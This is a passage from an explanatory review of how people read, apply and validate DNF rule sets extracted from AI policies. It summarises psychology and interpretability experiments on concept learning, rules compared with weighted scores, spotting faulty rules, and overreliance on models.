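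All these proofs depend on an accurate model of how the environment responds to each action. If that model is finite and small enough, an auditor may not need extracted rules. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses Storm, another model checker, to get exact safety results for the trained policy itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) covers solvers that analyse a policy's network directly and return a counterexample, a guarantee about the states the policy can reach, or a list of unsafe regions. A rule set can still help a person understand why such a policy passes or fails verification.

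## How people read and use DNF rules

Neither a proof nor a high fidelity score guarantees that a person can use a rule set. Experiments have measured three abilities in readers: working out what a model will do, noticing when it is wrong, and making good decisions with its help. A reader may do well at one and badly at another, and most experiments on DNF measure only the first of the three.

### Discovering a rule from examples

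Psychologists first compared AND and OR rules by asking people to discover a hidden rule. In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Bruner, Goodnow and Austin reported that people found OR rules harder to discover. People tended to look for features that the positive examples shared, which works well for AND rules. The positive examples of an OR rule may share no features, so it is better to study the negative examples, which lack every feature in the rule.

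Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) used eight objects that differed in three yes-or-no features. The rules that split them into four positive and four negative objects fall into six types, if we ignore which feature is which. Participants guessed each object's group and were then told whether they were right.

| Type | Rule | Literals in shortest formula | Literals in shortest DNF | Difficulty for people |
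|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a | 1 | 1 | easiest |
| II | exactly one of a and b | 4 | 4 | second easiest |
| III | b if a is true, otherwise c | 4 | 4 | middle |
| IV | at least two of a, b and c | 5 | 6 | middle |
| V | a is true exactly when b and c both are | 6 | 7 | middle |
| VI | an odd number of a, b and c | 10 | 12 | hardest |

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, proposed that a concept's difficulty depends on the length of its shortest formula. The formula may nest ANDs and ORs, so it can be shorter than the shortest DNF. Across dozens of concepts, formula length and whether positive objects were in the minority together accounted for about half of the variation in how well people learned them. Concepts with a minority of positive objects were easier, which can also explain why AND is easier than OR. "a AND b" and "a OR b" both have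 two literals, but the AND is true for one of the four combinations of values and the OR for three.

Feldman's formulas gave types III, IV and V six literals each, which matched the order of difficulty perfectly. In 2006 Ronaldo Vigo found shorter formulas for some types, and the match is worse with the corrected lengths in the table. Types II and III tie at four literals, although people learn type II more easily. Type II needs only two of the three features, which a count of literals doesn't reflect. The grid agent's rule for turning left, (L AND S) OR (NOT L AND G), is type III.

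### Applying a rule to a case

Someone given an extracted DNF has to apply the rule but not discover it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) tested whether DNF makes this easier than other logical forms. They built a sensible agent and a faulty one for each of three domains: motorway driving, emergency triage, and chopsticks, a game played with the fingers. They used Hayes and Shah's method to write a DNF describing when each agent took each action, then translated it into equivalent forms, including CNF, a decision diagram, a nested formula, and versions with negated groups such as "none of the following". Participants saw each formula as an indented list in English, read a situation, and decided whether the agent would take the action. Because some agents were faulty, participants couldn't answer by common sense alone.

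The 25 participants, recruited at MIT, answered 60 questions each. They were right 92.6% of the time, took 32.5 seconds per question on average, and rated their confidence at 4.56 out of 5. The table shows the p-value for each factor's effect, with values below 0.05 counted as significant.

| Factor | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Size of formula | 0.95 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
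| Negated groups | 0.046 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| OR of ANDs, as in DNF | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| AND of ORs, as in CNF | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Alternatives that exclude one another | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| No predicate shared between parts of an AND | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.040 |
| Tests one predicate at a time | 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.40 |

The domain had the most consistent effect. Seventeen participants called chopsticks the hardest domain, and some attributed this to the arithmetic it required. The effort of evaluating a predicate can therefore matter more than the form of the formula that contains it.

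The study found no advantage for DNF, but it can't show that all the forms are equally easy. Participants made only about 110 mistakes in 1,500 answers, which left little room for accuracy to differ between forms. The three weakest significant results, with p-values from 0.025 to 0.046, also deserve caution, because about one of the 24 tests would reach significance by chance.

Booth and colleagues had also dropped two forms after pilot participants refused to work through formulas that long. One of these forms has a term for every row of the truth table where the answer is yes, and each term includes every variable, so it is also a DNF. The null result therefore applies to short formulas, and being in DNF does not by itself make a formula readable.

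In interviews, most participants picked DNF or CNF as the easiest form. Many liked being able to stop reading a DNF as soon as they found a true term. When asked which connectives were hard, 23 of the 25 participants named "none of", and ten complained about double negatives. Baron, in a doctoral thesis on how programmers read code, found similar trouble with negation. In an experiment with 268 participants, the type and combination of negations affected both accuracy and speed. Conditions were easier when all or none of the variables were negated.

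How a model is laid out may matter to readers as much as its logic. Booth and colleagues describe an earlier study of credit applications in which 51 non-experts did better with decision tables than with trees or written rules. Two other studies found trees easier than rules, but one measured only accuracy and the other only how understandable people thought the models were. *Why? Why not? When?* (2021) compared pictures of an agent's behaviour with text explanations, and participants rated the pictures much easier to process. Such ratings are weak evidence of understanding, since people can find an explanation easy and still misread it.

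### Length, repeated conditions and new concepts

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, varied the size and structure of decision sets, which are unordered lists of if-then rules. They invented aliens with food preferences or medical needs so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw an alien's situation and a set of rules, and judged whether a given recommendation followed from them.

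The researchers recruited 100 people online for each of six experiments. They excluded about a quarter of the 600, nearly all for failing practice questions. The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change | Recipes | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 s | +3.3 s |
| One more term in the recommendation part of a line | +1.3 s | +1.7 s |
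| One more new concept | +8.4 s | +4.6 s |
| Writing new concepts out in full instead of defining them | −15.3 s | −11.8 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +2.4 s | +2.1 s |

Going from two lines to ten added roughly 30 seconds for recipes and 26 for medicine. Repeating conditions five times instead of once added only about nine seconds. That small increase is good for DNF, which often has to repeat a literal in several terms because it can't factor it out.

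One set of rules introduced a new concept by defining "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" on a separate line, then used "windy" in a later line. Another set put "checking the news or coughing" directly into the later line. Participants were faster with the second set and liked it more, which surprised the researchers. Naming a predicate can shorten a formula without making it quicker to use, at least when the reader has just met the name. The experiment didn't test names that readers already know, such as "fever", or definitions that replace hundreds of terms.

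Narayanan and colleagues conclude that these changes had little effect on accuracy, but length may have had a larger effect than they thought. Their regression weights for accuracy are −0.012 per line for recipes and −0.017 for medicine. They describe the model as a logistic regression, but logistic weights this small couldn't reach the reported significance with only about a thousand answers. If the weights are instead changes in the share of correct answers, going from two lines to ten lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points for recipes and 14 for medicine.

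That would conflict with Booth and colleagues' finding that size had no effect on accuracy. Differences between the studies could explain this, since one tested people in person, many with some experience of logic, and the other tested online workers who had an incentive to hurry. Checking a recommendation against a list of rules also requires finding the right line first, which gets harder as the list grows.

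Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, extended this work to two more tasks. Participants had to predict the output themselves, or decide whether a change to the input would make a recommendation right or wrong. New concepts again caused more difficulty than repeated conditions, and the pattern was similar in all the tasks. A designer who wants people to apply rules quickly should therefore limit the number of lines and unfamiliar definitions before trying to reduce repetition.

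### Rules against weighted scores

The main alternative to a DNF is a weighted score with a cut-off. Logicians call one way of writing it a *tooth expression*, after the symbol it uses. A reader can evaluate the threshold unit with weights of 4, 3, 2 and −2 either by adding up a few numbers or by checking a DNF with three terms.

Righetti, Porello and Confalonieri (2022), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Threshold Operators*, compared how accurately, quickly and confidently people used tooth expressions and DNFs, and how understandable they found them. Participants were generally faster with tooth expressions, and those less familiar with logic also found them more understandable. A shorter report on the study, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Tooth Expressions* (2022), describes two classification tasks and several types of DNF. Performance depended on the task, the type of DNF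 and the participant's background.

The choice of functions can also determine the result of such a comparison. No single tooth expression can represent (a AND b) OR (c AND d), so an experiment that translates tooth expressions into DNFs tests only functions that suit tooth expressions. Testing a rule made of a few unrelated exceptions could give the opposite result.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, found this kind of dependence with decision trees, whose paths to a yes are the terms of a DNF. In their main study, 340 people completed about 27,600 trials on wine quality or edible mushrooms, with each wine or mushroom described by six attributes. They saw weights, a tree, or both as an approximate explanation of a neural network. The two tasks were to predict the network's answer and to change one attribute so that the answer would change.

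Weights helped most with wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and trees helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. People were less accurate when they had to recall a tree than when they could see it, but their accuracy did not drop when they had to recall weights. With either form, it was harder for people to change the network's answer than to predict it. In principle a DNF makes such changes easy to find, but the participants could change only one attribute, and their explanation only approximated the network.

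Earlier comparisons between rules and weights disagree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to differences in tasks and data, and their own results support that explanation. An auditor choosing between a DNF and a scorecard for a source model should therefore first check which one matches the model with fewer parts. If people will have to apply the explanation from memory, that also favors weights.

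### Noticing that a rule is wrong

A person can apply a rule correctly and still fail to notice that it is dangerous. In the experiment by Booth and colleagues, one faulty driving agent merged left when there was a vehicle on its left and its exit was not next. Participants had to predict whether it would merge, so "yes" was the correct answer even though merging could cause a crash. Their 92.6% accuracy therefore measures how well they predicted the agents' behavior, not whether they noticed the faults.

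In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of logical constraints for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid, and asked whether the constraints would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to judge the constraints valid, so they did better on valid sets than on invalid ones, which a reviewer most needs to catch. They were about equally confident whether right or wrong, and those with experience of formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

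The 45% doesn't apply directly to DNF, because the constraints were in signal temporal logic, which describes behaviour over time. But validating a DNF would still differ from using it to predict one action. A reader can predict an action by considering one state, but has to consider every state with lava ahead to confirm that the agent always turns there. High accuracy on single cases is therefore poor evidence that people can validate a whole rule set. A solver is better suited to validation, though people still have to decide which properties it should check.

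Seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes experiments in which people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's full formula, and others saw only its output. Those who saw a formula with two features could best predict the model's output. But people who saw a formula were worse at detecting and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. It is an open question whether the list of terms in a DNF would distract people in the same way.

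### Planning with a flowchart

Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether flowcharts they made from three of AI-Interpret's formulas helped people plan in the monkey game, where revealing a hidden reward costs $1. They translated the predicates into plain questions, such as "Was the previously observed value a 48?", and revised the wording after pilot tests. The experiments therefore tested edited flowcharts rather than raw DNF formulas.

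In each of the first three experiments, one group planned with a flowchart and another planned without one. Agreement is the share of a player's clicks that fit the flowchart, with a penalty for clicking too little. The score is the value of the best route revealed so far, minus the cost of the clicks. All figures for players are medians.

| Where rewards vary most | Players | Agreement without flowchart | With flowchart | Score without flowchart | With flowchart | Score of the flowchart's own strategy |
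|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the tree | 157 | 46.6% | 74.1% | 33.25 | 36.80 | 39.17 |
| Bottom of the tree | 146 | 44.7% | 65.7% | 22.85 | 24.45 | 28.47 |
| Same at every level | 119 | 33.5% | 54.0% | 4.00 | 6.20 | 7.03 |

The flowchart raised scores significantly in the first and third games, where people's intuition did badly, but not in the second (p = 0.14), where their habit of checking the nearest rewards already works well.

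Agreement rose partly because the researchers told the flowchart group to follow the flowchart and paid them a bonus for doing so. The other group's bonus depended on its score. The score is better evidence that the flowcharts helped, because it rose even though the flowchart group had no direct financial reason to raise it.

Even with these incentives, many people did not follow the flowchart closely. The share who reached 80% agreement was 48% in the first game, 37% in the second and 25% in the third, which had the most complicated flowchart. Training for the third game was also much longer, with sessions averaging 51 minutes. People may be unable to follow a policy reliably even when its description is short.

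A fourth experiment, with 440 people after exclusions, compared using the flowcharts to receiving feedback. After each round, the feedback group learned whether their first move had been the best one, and a wrong move brought a time penalty. Median agreement was 49.8% with flowcharts and 34.9% with feedback, and median scores were 20.10 and 14.25. These medians combine three games with very different typical scores, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The flowcharts again had a significant advantage in the first and third games but not in the second.

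The feedback was a weak comparison because it addressed only the move, not the clicks that led to it. Feedback on each click might have worked better. The flowchart also stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiments show that people could use the strategy with help, but not that they would remember it.

### When an easier rule leads to worse decisions

Someone using a fallible model has to know when to ignore it. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, gave people the same model either as a DNF or as a score function. The two versions always gave the same output, but people relied more on the score function and made worse errors with it. When the researchers replaced the score function's whole-number weights with less tidy ones, people behaved much as they did with the DNF. The abstract doesn't give the size of these differences.

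The effect of untidy weights suggests that the DNF's advantage did not come from its logical structure. Decimals make a score harder to work with and add no information about when it is wrong. Plausibly, people trusted the tidy score because it looked simple, and thought for themselves because the untidy one looked more complicated.

A difference in task can explain the apparent conflict with the tooth experiments, where weighted scores did better than DNFs. In those experiments, people had to apply a rule, so rules that were quick and easy to use had an advantage. When people have to decide whether to trust a model, the same ease can encourage them to follow its mistakes. No single experiment here measured both effects.

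In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) compared interpretable models with a black box. They accounted for participants' prior beliefs and calculated how much reliance was reasonable given the available information. Interpretable models could lead people to rely on them too much, and the degree of overreliance varied between models that researchers would consider equally interpretable.

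Relying less on a model helps only when people reject its bad advice. If the model is usually right and the user is usually wrong, a DNF that makes the user hesitate will lead to worse decisions than a score that the user follows. An experiment could separate caution from understanding by showing people the DNF or the score with a mostly reliable model and a mostly unreliable one. If the DNF makes people more cautious in general, they should do better with it only when the model is unreliable. If it helps them recognise mistakes, they should reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice.
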